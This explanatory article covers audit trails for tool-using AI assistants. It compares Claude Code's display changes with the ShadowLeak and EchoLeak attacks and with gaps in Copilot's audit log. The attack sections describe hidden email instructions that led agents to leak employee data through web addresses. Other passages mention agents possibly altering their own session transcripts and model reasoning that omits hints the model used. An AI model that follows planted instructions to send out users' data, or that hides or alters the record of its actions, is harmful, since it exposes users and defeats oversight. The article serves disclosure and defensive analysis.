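# Audit trails for AI assistants: what can be seen of the actions they take through tools

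## How a tool call works and where it leaves a record

An audit trail for an AI assistant is the set of records that lets a person trace one of the assistant's actions from the request that started it to its effect. A chatbot that only answers questions hardly needs one, since its whole output is in the conversation. Assistants that read files, send messages and change records in other systems have more need of one. They do these things through tools, which are software outside the model, such as a calendar search, a mail sender or a database query. The chat window may show every use of a tool, only a one-line notice, or nothing.

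A tool call is a structured request that a model makes and software outside the model carries out. The agent runtime is the program that runs the model in a loop, executes its tool calls and returns the results. A connector lets an assistant use an outside service, such as a mailbox, with the user's permission. Some connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets assistants find and call tools on separate servers.

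Suppose a user tells an assistant connected to their calendar and mailbox, "Move Thursday's meeting to Friday at two and tell the client." A few seconds later the assistant replies, "Done. The meeting is now on Friday and I've let the client know." Almost everything that anyone might later want to check happened between the request and the reply.

### One errand, step by step

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model outputs requests in that form. Another program has to carry out those requests, so the model never accesses the calendar directly.

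The runtime first sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a description and a schema (a formal statement of the inputs it accepts). The model returns a small block of data instead of a chatbot's usual answer. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the block's three parts: a unique identifier, the name of the tool and an object containing the input. For the errand, the first block is probably a calendar search with Thursday's date in it.

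At this point the tool has been requested but has not run. The runtime checks the request against any rules its developers or the user have set. It may proceed at once, wait for the user to click "allow", or refuse. If it proceeds, it either runs the tool itself or passes the request to a tool server. Under MCP, it passes the request as a "tools/call" message. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, lists the message's contents as the tool's name, its arguments, and some metadata about the protocol version and the software making the call. The tool server then contacts the calendar service over its own connection and sends back a result containing content and a flag that marks errors.

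The runtime adds that result to the conversation, labels it with the tool call's identifier, and sends the whole conversation to the model again. Suppose the search found two meetings on Thursday, one with the client and one internal. The model then outputs a call that changes the time of the client meeting. After the runtime sends back the result, the model outputs a call that sends an email to an address from the meeting's attendee list. After the next result, the model outputs plain text with no tool call, and the loop ends. The user sees one reply, which took three tool calls and four requests to the model.

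A failed attempt can lead to more tool calls. If the calendar rejects the new time because the date is in the wrong format, the tool server returns an error. MCP recommends that the runtime pass such errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and retry. The user may never learn that the first attempt failed.

Even the runtime cannot observe what happens inside a tool. MCP defines how a request travels and how a result returns, but not what the tool does in between, according to a post on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish. A tool that runs a database query might start other programs or open further connections, and the agent gets only the result. In the meeting example, a calendar tool might also send updated invitations to every attendee, so the client would be told about the new time twice, once in a message that the model never requested.

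### The chat window is a display

Nothing in this process requires a product to show its user anything. The MCP specification leaves the form of user interaction open. It recommends visual indicators when a tool runs, confirmation prompts, a display of the tool's inputs before the call, and logging of tool use for audit purposes. But each of these is marked SHOULD, which in standards language means a recommendation rather than a requirement (MUST). An assistant can therefore move the meeting, email the client, and show the user only a single sentence, while still complying with the protocol.

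The chat shows a representation of the underlying events, and designers choose which events to include, how to word them and which to collapse. One product shows "Searched calendar", another also shows the arguments passed to the tool, and a third shows nothing until the final text. The final text calls for particular caution as a record because the model generates it and can misdescribe the actions that preceded it.

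The stored copy of the chat can also lack a record of the tool call. *The Audit Trail Mismatch* (tianpan.co, 2026), a post on a software engineering blog, describes a user's request to send a quarterly report to a finance chief. The chat log in that scenario holds the user's text, the visible answer, and identifiers for the turn and the session, but no tool call, because its developers built it before the product had tools. The scenario is illustrative and the post gives no count of how common this is, but it is believable that an old log would keep recording only what it was built to record.

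The display can reasonably be kept short, since few people want to read four model requests to learn that a meeting was moved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on agents that work with little supervision, recommends different views for different readers. Users would see the current state and the steps that have consequences. Developers would see detailed sequences and errors, and auditors would see policy versions, the scope of the agent's credentials and any overrides. The paper also recommends a view for the person affected, whom most designs leave out. That person should be able to see the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy. In the errand, the person affected is the client, who has no access to the chat.

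All of these views presuppose a fuller record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks agent developers to log inputs, tool invocations, parameters, outputs and outcomes, and to provide an interface through which end users can inspect what the agent did on their behalf. A short display is a reasonable product decision when a full log is kept, but without that log the display is the only record.

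### Where the tool runs

Who could have kept a record depends on whose computer executed the call.

Some tools run on the user's own machine, which is common when an assistant works inside a programmer's editor. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how the runtime starts the server for such a tool as a subprocess, a program running under its own. The two exchange messages over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. These messages never reach a network, so a company that monitors its network traffic will have no record of them, and it has nowhere to place a gateway that could read them. The tool server may write log messages to a separate channel, but the runtime is allowed to ignore them.

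Kovrr's *Inside the Tool Call, and Who Can See It* (2026) adds that security software on the machine does not help much either. Such software watches processes, files and system calls, so it may record that the agent started another program, but not which function the agent requested or what came back. Kovrr sells monitoring software and has an interest in finding gaps, but its point about local tools follows from the protocol's text.

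A tool server that runs locally can still send data off the machine. One that edits a cloud calendar, for example, has to contact the calendar service, and a network monitor can register that connection even if it cannot read it. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) disputes the assumption that a locally run assistant keeps data private. For example, a question about the weather at a doctor's office sends the office's coordinates to a third party. The paper reports that in preliminary tests on a prototype smart-home agent, most tool calls leaked personal or sensitive contextual information in the request parameters alone. These requests can also help an auditor, because the third party now holds a record that the user's machine may lack.

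Some tools run on the servers of the company that provides the model, as Anthropic's web search, web page retrieval and code execution do. A single request from a developer's application can trigger several searches on Anthropic's servers, and these operations usually finish before the application receives a response. The response lists what ran and what came back. However, the tools' outgoing requests don't pass through the user's machine or the employer's network, so any record of them begins with the provider. Kovrr notes that business customers of the major providers can access such records through administrative or compliance interfaces, under the provider's retention terms.

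In the remaining arrangement, a third party such as the calendar company operates the tool server, so the call does cross a network. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specifies that each message travels as its own web request. The sender must copy the message type and tool name into the headers, the labelled lines at the top of the request, so that gateways and monitoring tools can inspect calls without parsing the body. The arguments stay in the body unless the tool's developer marks one for copying, which the specification advises against for passwords and personal data. A gateway that logs only headers would therefore record "update event" but not which event. To read even the headers, the gateway must decrypt the traffic. Kovrr observes that an ordinary gateway records only a connection to a permitted address.

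The third party's view is limited in a different way. CloudBees lets assistants reach its software platform through MCP, and its notice *Understanding MCP privacy and data handling* lists the tool calls, their parameters and the user's account as the data it receives. The company does not receive the user's conversation with the assistant. This is good for privacy, but it means the tool's operator cannot tell what prompted a request. The July 2026 revision of MCP also removed sessions from the protocol, so a tool server cannot rely on the connection to identify the calendar search and the calendar change as parts of the same task.

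### Four records of one meeting

Up to four kinds of record may exist for the meeting. The table shows a typical arrangement, but products vary, and the third row may be empty if the tool runs locally.

| Record | What it holds | Who can usually read it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The user's request, the assistant's reply, and any steps the designers chose to display | The user; the company that runs the assistant | Arguments, results and failed attempts, unless the display includes them |
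| Agent runtime | Prompts, model output, each tool call with its arguments, each result | Whoever operates the runtime: the user for a local program, otherwise the provider or the employer's administrators | What the tool did between request and result; any outside confirmation |
| Connector or gateway | Tool name, time, account, outcome, and sometimes the arguments | The tool's operator or the employer's IT staff | The conversation; calls that took another path |
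| Calendar and mail services | The event with its new time; the message with its recipient and time of sending | The account holder for the items; the services' administrators for the logs | The request behind the change, and often any sign that an assistant made it |

Different parties write the records in these four rows, and who writes a record matters as much as what it contains. The runtime's record is the most detailed, but it is written by the party being audited. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that, by default, no independent record covers each action. For this errand, the calendar and mail services come close to providing one because they are separate companies with their own logs. If the user had asked the assistant to reorganise a folder on a laptop, there might be no independent record.

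### Log, transcript, trace, provenance, audit trail

Writers use several words for these records, sometimes interchangeably. A log is any sequence of dated entries that a program writes about its own activity. An audit log is a record of who did what and when, kept so that others can check it later. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *audit log* in its glossary as "a chronological record of system activities". A transcript is the agent runtime's full record of a session, with prompts, model output, tool calls and tool results. It can serve as an audit log, but many transcripts are debugging aids that the runtime's operator may delete at will.

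A trace is the record of one request across several programs, and a span is one timed step in it. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), which describes a system of five cooperating agents, counts each agent invocation, model call and tool call as one span. By that count, the meeting errand produces eight spans: one for the invocation, four for the model calls and three for the tool calls. In the paper's system, each agent writes its own log, so following a request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached.

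Provenance is the record of where a piece of data or an action came from and what influenced it. A trace shows that the calendar search came before the email, but provenance is needed to show whether the recipient's address came from the search result or from an older message in the mailbox.

An audit trail is the most demanding of these. NIST defines it as a record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation "from inception to results". This implies a single record, but with an assistant, three or four parties hold the pieces, under identifiers that often do not match, so the trail exists only once someone has joined them.

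### What a trail has to answer

A user, an employer or a court would mostly want the joined record to show what the assistant did, on whose authority, with what effect, and why. These questions call for different evidence, and good evidence on one can leave another unanswered.

What was done is the easiest part to record, and security auditors have long had a checklist for it. Under Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, one organisation's statement of a standard US government control, each audit record should establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. For tool calls, the arguments matter just as much. A record that an email was sent is nearly useless without the recipient. Yet Zhao finds that the seven minimum audit fields in a September 2026 draft standard on identity for AI agents include the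 requested action but not arguments such as the recipient.

Authority is harder to trace, because a tool call looks the same whether or not anyone approved it. According to an explainer from TinyFish, the MCP request has no field for who authorised the call, under what policy or with what limits. The explainer covers an earlier revision, but the metadata that the July 2026 revision requires does not supply this information either. For remote tools, proof of permission is sent separately, as a token in a header. The token shows that the connection is valid, but not that the user wanted a particular action, such as moving a meeting. Local tools do not use MCP's authorisation procedure. A glossary by Zuplo says they take credentials from the environment, meaning settings already on the machine.

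Zhao illustrates the difference with a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email from its document agent. Three systems keep records: the agent, the authorisation server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway. For one email, all three records match. The server logged a named person's approval for that recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery of a matching attachment four seconds later. For another email, the agent logged a confirmation click in its own chat interface and the gateway logged a delivery, but the server has no record of a permission for it. The click shows only that the interface registered an event under someone's account. If the server's log is complete, this one email refutes the firm's claim.

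Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that no amount of ordinary logging can recover the authority behind an action after the fact. If the meeting's owner had also given the assistant a standing instruction to keep Thursdays free, the calendar log would show the same agent, account and change whichever instruction the assistant was following. Their worked example doesn't demonstrate this, because the two allocations of actions to instructions that it contrasts are identical. The argument still holds, because a log with no field for the instruction behind an action is consistent with any allocation, so the authority must be recorded when the action happens.

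A successful result in the transcript means that the tool server reported success, so the effect has to be checked at the receiving end. The calendar service can confirm whether the event moved. Whether the email arrived depends on mail servers further on, which may return it an hour after the assistant wrote "Done". tianpan.co recommends storing together what the user asked for, what the agent decided and what the tool executed, because investigators look for discrepancies between them. In the errand, for example, the user might have meant the client's project manager, but the email went to everyone on the attendee list.

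The AU-3 checklist does not cover why an action was taken. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that logs include the instruction behind each call, the outputs that fed later decisions, and provenance links between them. It says those links take the most resources to record and query at scale, but an investigator would want them most if something odd had happened. For example, an outsider might have added the line "always copy the sales team on changes" to the description of the Thursday meeting, and the assistant might have complied. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the assistant follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if the user had given them. Every record of the email would be accurate and the account would be the user's own, so only the link from the calendar text to the recipient list would explain why the sales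 team was copied. The assistant's own explanation would be weak evidence. Even with every record present, no log can show what the person who clicked "confirm" in Zhao's case understood or intended.

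## Claude Code: an interface that stopped naming the files it read

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and reads, searches and edits the files of a software project on the user's machine. Until early 2026, it displayed the name of each file as the model read it. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) reproduces the older display, which listed package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md separately, with the number of lines read from each. Version 2.1.20 replaced such lists with a single line, such as "Read 3 files", and hid search patterns in the same way.

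Version 2.1.20 came out on 27 January 2026. Its entry in the changelog, Anthropic's (2026) public list of changes in each release, does not announce the new display. The entry mentions "collapsed read/search groups" only in describing a change of verb tense, from "Reading" during the work to "Read" afterwards. An entry of 7 January lists fixes to a collapsed "Reading X files…" line, so some form of the display already existed by then. Users filed bug reports, and a developer writing as Yoshi published a post titled *Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down*. The argument moved to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, answered at length under the name bcherny.

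The interface still showed the count, and probably still showed file edits. Sawers writes that it also showed less detail about modified files, but the changelog's name for the collapsed groups mentions only reads and searches.

To see more, a user pressed Ctrl+O. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a design document for a rival coding agent, describes the shortcut as switching Claude Code between two screens, a compact view and a transcript view. In January, cboone's *verbose mode* (2026) had recommended the transcript view because it showed everything the model was thinking through. Someone who wanted three file names had to open this view, which also contained the model's reasoning, file contents and the output of subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). One user in the Hacker News thread found that even this view showed only the last four messages, and that seeing the rest took another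 key combination.

### The names were still on disk

Anthropic had changed the display but not the session logs. Claude Code stores a transcript of each session in a folder on the user's machine, and one annoyed developer built a free program, claude-devtools, that reads these logs as Claude Code writes them. Sawers reports that the program could reconstruct file reads, writes, searches and tool calls from the logs.

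So a file read could be logged without being shown to the user. The log is enough for an investigator a week later. It is much less useful to the user, who could have stopped the agent while it was working but would have needed a second program open to know there was a reason to.

According to Anthropic's settings documentation, Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default, and users can turn them off. The transcripts are stored on the same machine the agent works on. The July 2026 release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205*, list a new rule against tampering with transcript files in auto mode, where an automatic classifier decides which tool calls may go ahead. Anthropic presumably thought the agent might otherwise alter the record of its own session.

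The count on the screen was also sometimes wrong. Anthropic's changelog for 7 January describes a bug where Claude Code did not count files that the model read through shell commands, so it could display "Read 0 files" when the model had read several. On 18 February the company fixed a progress indicator that overstated the number of tool uses. Such mistakes are harder to spot when the file names are hidden, because the user has nothing to compare the number to.

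### What developers did with the file names

Many of the objections concerned the start of a task. A chief technology officer in the Hacker News thread described a large shared codebase in which files containing the word "payment" or "onboarding" can belong to different parts of the business. He wrote that Claude picked the wrong ones at least once a day, usually because he had written the prompt in a hurry. He wanted to see what Claude was reading in the first three seconds. Once he saw it was in the right place, he moved on to another session.

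Other users relied on the file names to save money. One had often interrupted a run after seeing which files the model was reading, and estimated that adding a little context at that point saved thousands of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Another complained that he now had to wait for the finished edits to see that a run was misdirected, and by then it might have cost five or ten dollars.

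The security argument came from a user who had seen Claude Code read his SSH key file, a credential for logging in to other computers, and had reported it to Anthropic on 8 January. He wrote that without the line on the screen, he wouldn't have known the extent of the problem. A second user replied that nobody should rely on catching one message in a stream of output, because attention lapses and an agent can reach a key in ways that no file-read line would show. The reply is right about prevention, since Claude Code's settings let users write rules that block access to particular files instead of just reporting it. But people write those rules for dangers they already know about, and this user discovered the danger by seeing a file name he didn't expect.

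### Anthropic's case for showing less

Cherny based his argument on the growing length of sessions. When Claude Code launched, he wrote, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026, Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. Each run now contained many more tool calls, and a terminal has little room and only one font size to display them. Users did not want to "drown in a sea of log output" while looking for the few calls or edits that mattered to them. His answer was progressive disclosure, a design principle in which the default screen shows the most relevant information and users open the rest when they need it.

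He also pointed to slow terminals, which stutter when a program prints a lot of text at once. Several programmers disputed this, noting that terminals have printed around a megabyte a second for decades. They may well be right, but the point about attention doesn't depend on terminal speed, because someone still has to read the output however fast it prints.

Some users do want less detail. *Claude Code for Everything*, by amanparmar3, recommends an even sparser view for the end of a long task, when the user wants the outcome without scrolling through 40 file reads and 12 searches.

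Anthropic's staff had used the new display for more than a month before the release. Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, but that it "missed the mark for a subset of our users". He gave no figures for either group.

### Detail and attention

The thread doesn't establish that people supervised Claude Code better when it named the files. Its evidence is a handful of individual reports, and the sample is skewed because users who caught a wrong file are more likely to remember and report it than users who let the file names scroll past. Cherny's evidence is no better for the opposite conclusion, since people can prefer a quieter screen and miss more errors on it. Neither side gave the share of wrong reads that users stop under each display, which would settle the question.

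Still, the thread gives good reason to think the amount of output is the wrong thing to argue about. The technology officer needed only a few seconds and a few lines of output for his check. The remaining hours of output would not have helped him, and he objected when Cherny sent him to verbose mode, which he thought would show him all of it.

The count takes up a line and gives the reader very little information. One commenter asked what use "Read 4 files" was to anyone, and suggested that a spinner would do as well. Cherny answered that Anthropic did not want to hide everything, and that with future models "we may be able to hide more". The count can sometimes warn of a problem, as "Read 60 files" would after a request to fix a spelling mistake. But developers can't tell from it whether Claude read the right four files or the wrong four, which is what they had been checking.

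Extra detail is also a greater burden for some users than others. A blind programmer in the thread, who heads technology at an accessibility company, explained that a screen reader speaks every line in order, so he can't glance at output or skip past it. After the change, he could either hear a number that was useless to him or listen to reasoning and whole files to get one path. The old display had suited him because it was short and specific.

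*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends separate views for users and developers. This doesn't fit Claude Code neatly, because its user is usually a developer and may want either view at different times. Several people in the thread asked for a simple on/off setting for file paths.

### What Anthropic changed in response

Anthropic instead changed the existing verbose mode to show file paths and search patterns, and moved the reasoning and other detail it had previously shown behind Ctrl+O. This met most of the original request, but many users did not realise it because they still associated "verbose mode" with the large amount of text it used to show. Cherny conceded that "we probably should have renamed it".

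Another user's scripts ran Claude Code in verbose mode and kept the output as a log, and he now expected to have to rebuild them. Anyone who uses display output as a record takes this risk, because the tool's developer can redesign the display for reasons unrelated to record-keeping.

More of the detail returned to the default view within weeks. According to Anthropic's changelog, from 17 February the interface showed the current file or search pattern beneath the collapsed line while work was in progress. This helps a user who is watching, but is less useful to one who looks later, when only the summary is left.

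In April Anthropic announced an optional focus view that shows only the user's last prompt, a one-line summary of tool use with the size of the edits, and the final response. At first, Ctrl+O opened focus view in one display mode, although elsewhere the same key revealed more detail. *Claude Code Digest* (2026) reports that by 16 April a separate command controlled focus view and Ctrl+O only turned the detailed transcript on and off.

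Claude Code still collapses its display in late 2026, but users have more ways to avoid or expand it. *UI & Display*, an unofficial copy of the settings documentation, lists a setting that starts Claude Code in the default, verbose or focus view. According to Anthropic's autumn documentation, users can click a collapsed tool result to see the call and its full output. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* still lists Ctrl+O as the key for the transcript viewer. A screen reader mode, added in mid-2026, produces flat text without borders or animations.

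Anthropic's changelog for the weeks around the start of November lists several changes to do with what users can see before or after a decision. Since 30 October, Claude Code has not let users approve a previously blocked call that they can't read in full, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal window. On 3 November, Anthropic added a notice for when auto mode's check returns no answer on a subagent's tool call. Such cases "used to leave nothing in the main view".

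Mods are add-ons that can make their own tool calls, and Claude can write them. Since a change on 9 November, these calls no longer raise a permission prompt, even where the user has set a rule to ask, although rules that deny an action still apply. This reduces what users see, because prompts also display actions, and they are the display many users are most likely to read.

### The model's reasoning

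Claude Code also began to show less of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers or acts. In a comment from around April 2026, Cherny explained that a setting dated 12 February hides this text from the interface "since most people don't look at it". Hiding it also saves time, because Anthropic no longer has to generate the summaries it used to show users, who can turn them back on. Cherny said the change affects only the interface and not how the model reasons.

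Developers remained uneasy. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from workshops in London, where developers worried about who is accountable when agents work for hours or days with little supervision. Some pointed out that the latest versions no longer displayed the reasoning. Cat Wu, the head of product for Claude Code, told Bloomberg that the system was "incredibly secure", which doesn't address accountability.

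Reasoning text is weaker evidence than a file name, because the file name comes from a tool call that the runtime carried out, while the reasoning is the model's own account. A user replying to Cherny quoted Anthropic's research on older models, which found that when the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Other users still found the reasoning useful. One said it helped him work out what had gone wrong when he rolled back a failed run, and another often noticed from it that he had left an instruction out of his prompt.

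Display and behaviour are also harder to separate than Cherny's description suggests. In an engineering post, Anthropic described a bug that kept dropping the model's earlier thinking, so Claude worked with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. A separate change to how the product displays thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and the company's testers missed it.

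Unlike hiding the file names, hiding the reasoning also affects the stored record. Cherny wrote that with the setting on, the transcripts on the user's machine don't contain the raw thinking. He was answering someone who had analysed stored transcripts and concluded that the model's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February. Cherny agreed that two other changes that winter could have affected how long the model thinks, but thought the missing text had probably skewed the analysis. Someone who reads those files without knowing about the setting could easily assume that the missing reasoning never happened.

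## ShadowLeak: a request sent from the provider's servers

When Claude Code stopped displaying file names, it still kept them in a log on the user's disk. An assistant that runs on its provider's servers leaves no such log on the user's machine. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that the security company Radware demonstrated in 2025, shows how this can affect a user.

OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025. The user sets a topic, and the agent spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and documents before it returns a report with links to its sources. Users can also connect it to Gmail and other services so that it can research their own messages and files. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test with a mailbox that held two relevant emails. One was a genuine personnel message with an employee's name and address, and the other, sent by the researchers, contained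 instructions that a human reader would not notice. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails, the agent read both, followed the instructions, and sent the employee's details to a server outside the company by including them in a web address it opened. ChatGPT did not ask the user to confirm the request or show it in the interface.

Opening a page is enough to send data because the request includes the full address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. Whoever runs the site can read the employee's details in its log.

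### Who could have recorded the request

The agent read messages through the Gmail connector and opened the outside address with its browsing tool. OpenAI's servers carried out both operations.

The user's screen showed the question and, some minutes later, the finished report. It may also have shown parts of the model's reasoning, which Radware mentions the model exposed while the researchers were developing the attack. A user who followed that text closely might have noticed something odd, but few people would watch it for up to half an hour, and the text does not list the requests that went out.

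Like requests from other tools that a provider runs, the request to the outside server did not pass through the user's device or the employer's network. Security software on the device could have recorded the connection to OpenAI, but not this request.

An employer's gateway that decrypts traffic might have recorded the user's question and the report, but both would look harmless. Even the emails the assistant read bypassed the gateway, because they travelled from Google's servers to OpenAI's.

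Gmail's logs would probably have shown ChatGPT reading messages with the user's permission. The user had asked it to do that, so the entries would look the same whether or not the agent then leaked anything. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes the researchers: "From the outside, the traffic looks like sanctioned assistant activity." The mailbox also held the malicious email. An investigator who knew to look for hidden text could find the outside address in it, but couldn't tell from the email whether the agent had ever opened that address.

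OpenAI's runtime received the model's call to open the address, and its servers sent the request. OpenAI was the only party on the user's side that could have recorded both the mailbox read and the outgoing request and tied them to one conversation. Radware's tests can't show whether OpenAI kept such a record.

The server that received the data could also log the request. Radware controlled that server in the demonstration, which is presumably how the researchers knew the details had arrived, but in a real attack it would belong to the attacker.

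### EchoLeak and the user's own client

Three months before Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs that attack from public material. As in ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions led the assistant to put private data into a web address. But it was the user's client, such as Outlook or Teams, that tried to open the address, rather than Copilot. Copilot included the address in its answer as the location of an image, and the client tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the answer.

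The employee's machine therefore sent the first request, which could have left traces in several places. The user might have seen a broken image, although Reddy and Gujral note that this would look like an ordinary fault. The stored answer could still contain the image's address. The employer's gateway could have logged the whole request, including the data, if it decrypted traffic.

An investigator would still have needed some luck to find those traces. Copilot's interface loaded images only from permitted addresses, so the attack went through a permitted Microsoft Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server. A gateway that logged only destinations would have recorded a connection to Microsoft, which is routine in an office that uses Teams.

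Because of this relay, a provider's server probably passed on the data in both attacks, so the contrast with ShadowLeak is a little less clear than Radware's account suggests. The important difference is at the start of the path, where the employer had one chance to record the data as it left in EchoLeak and none in ShadowLeak. Reddy and Gujral did not run the attack, so what an employer's log would have held is inferred from the path, not measured.

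### Disclosure and possible exploitation

Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, which passes such reports to companies, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the report and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* reports that Radware confirmed the attack no longer works but believes much of what attackers could exploit "remains undiscovered".

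Radware sells security products, and its report favors continuous monitoring of what agents do and ends by inviting readers to try its own protection for AI agents. But the central finding doesn't depend on trusting Radware, because OpenAI fixed the flaw and later used the researchers' email as an example in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Radware reports that the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, while OpenAI reports 50% for one particular user request. These figures may both be right, since Radware had several versions of the email and neither company gives the number of trials.

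In a press release, Radware (2025) claims that the attack leaves "no network level evidence". Radware infers this from the fact that the request started on OpenAI's servers, and describes no test against monitoring products. The inference is sound for the customer's own network, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's.

No criminal is known to have used ShadowLeak, and a Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit it. This is weak reassurance, because Radware had no access to OpenAI's servers and, by its own account, victims would have had almost nothing to find. OpenAI was in the best position to search for earlier cases. Its spokesperson confirmed the bug report to The Record but, in the statement quoted there, did not say whether anyone had used the flaw. For EchoLeak, Microsoft itself said that it had no evidence of exploitation.

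Radware has since made the stronger claim that attackers "are already exploiting" the blind spot around agents that run in the cloud. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* quoted this warning in January 2026, in which Radware named no incident. Radware was then publicising a follow-up finding called ZombieAgent. OpenAI had fixed the flaw in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

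### What users can now see

OpenAI's January 2026 post describes a check on the addresses that its agents open. An agent may load an address automatically only if that exact address is already in an independent index of public web addresses, built without access to anyone's conversations. An address made from the contents of someone's mailbox would almost certainly not be in the index. If an address is missing from the index, ChatGPT either has the agent try a different site or shows the user a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

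By March OpenAI was calling this mechanism Safe Url and had applied it to searches and page visits in Deep Research. The user may now see the information that would be sent, and can refuse. For a case like ShadowLeak this is better than a log because it comes before the data leaves. But ChatGPT may instead block the address and send the agent elsewhere. Neither post says that the user will be told when this happens, so they might never learn that someone had planted instructions in their mailbox.

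OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) also announced ways to limit what an agent can do. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that turns Deep Research off and limits browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI first offered it to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June 2026. The labels mark features with unresolved network risks, so that people know about the risks before they turn the features on. These measures may prevent a leak, but they don't add to the record of one. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page from autumn 2026, confirms that the setting does not by itself change which compliance records are available.

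Approval prompts also show users only some of an assistant's actions. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that administrators can make ChatGPT ask before it reads from a connected app, or only before it changes something there. Neither setting would have helped much against ShadowLeak, because the user wanted the agent to read the mail, and the data left through the browsing tool, which these app settings don't cover.

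### What organisations can now log

When Radware ran its tests, large customers could already export several kinds of records from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) lists conversations, uploaded files, memories and user accounts among them, but not connector calls. In December 2025 OpenAI made this export part of a new Compliance Logs Platform, which delivers log files that OpenAI describes as immutable. At launch, the platform added logs of administrators' actions, user logins and the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

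By late 2026 the platform also covered connectors, which OpenAI now calls apps. App-activity records can include a request to an app and information about the response. App-authentication records can show when someone connected or disconnected an account. If an attack like ShadowLeak happened today, the activity records might show which messages the agent fetched, possibly including the malicious email.

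However, only eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces can use the platform. Individuals and firms on the cheaper Business plan can't, although they can connect a mailbox. Coverage also varies by app, and OpenAI advises customers to confirm what the platform exports for each one before relying on the logs for compliance.

The records also arrive late and are available only briefly. Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation*, a guide from a data security vendor, says that events may take up to 30 minutes to appear. That is as long as the longest typical Deep Research run, so a security team could easily receive the record after the data had left. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, documentation for a service that copies data between systems, says that the service can fetch only the last 30 days of the app logs because OpenAI limits access. Radware published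 its findings about six weeks after OpenAI fixed the flaw. With a 30-day limit, an employer that started looking that day would have found no logs from the period when the attack worked, unless it had been exporting them all along.

It is also unclear whether the logs would include the request that carried the data out. OpenAI's description of app-activity records covers requests to apps, such as the one that read the mailbox, but Deep Research sent the employee's details with its browsing tool. The February 2026 announcement promises administrators visibility into "app usage, shared data, and connected sources" and doesn't mention the web addresses that an agent opens. Some of those addresses may appear in the conversation logs, but a customer would have to run a test to find out.

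## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an audit log that missed file accesses

Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot have a log of what the assistant reads for their staff, but in the summer of 2025, and possibly for a year before that, the log left out some of the files Copilot read. The customers in Radware's ShadowLeak scenario had no log of their own that could have recorded the theft.

### What a Copilot entry holds

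Microsoft 365 keeps one audit log of what users and administrators do, and customers search it through Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools. When an employee opens a document in SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, the log gets a FileAccessed entry. When the employee asks Copilot to summarise the same document, the log gets a CopilotInteraction entry instead. Zack Korman, who discovered the missed file accesses, thinks using a different entry is correct. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that it would be odd to log the employee as having opened a file that only Copilot opened.

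A CopilotInteraction entry records the user, the time and the application. It also has a field called AccessedResources, which should name every file, email or other item that Copilot accessed for the request. For each item, the field can give the location, the sensitivity label and whether Copilot read, created or modified it. The entry identifies the prompt and the response by number but doesn't include their text. Microsoft stores the text in the user's mailbox, and compliance staff need other tools and permissions to read it. So the log can show that Copilot read a salary spreadsheet for someone at 10:02, but not what the person asked.

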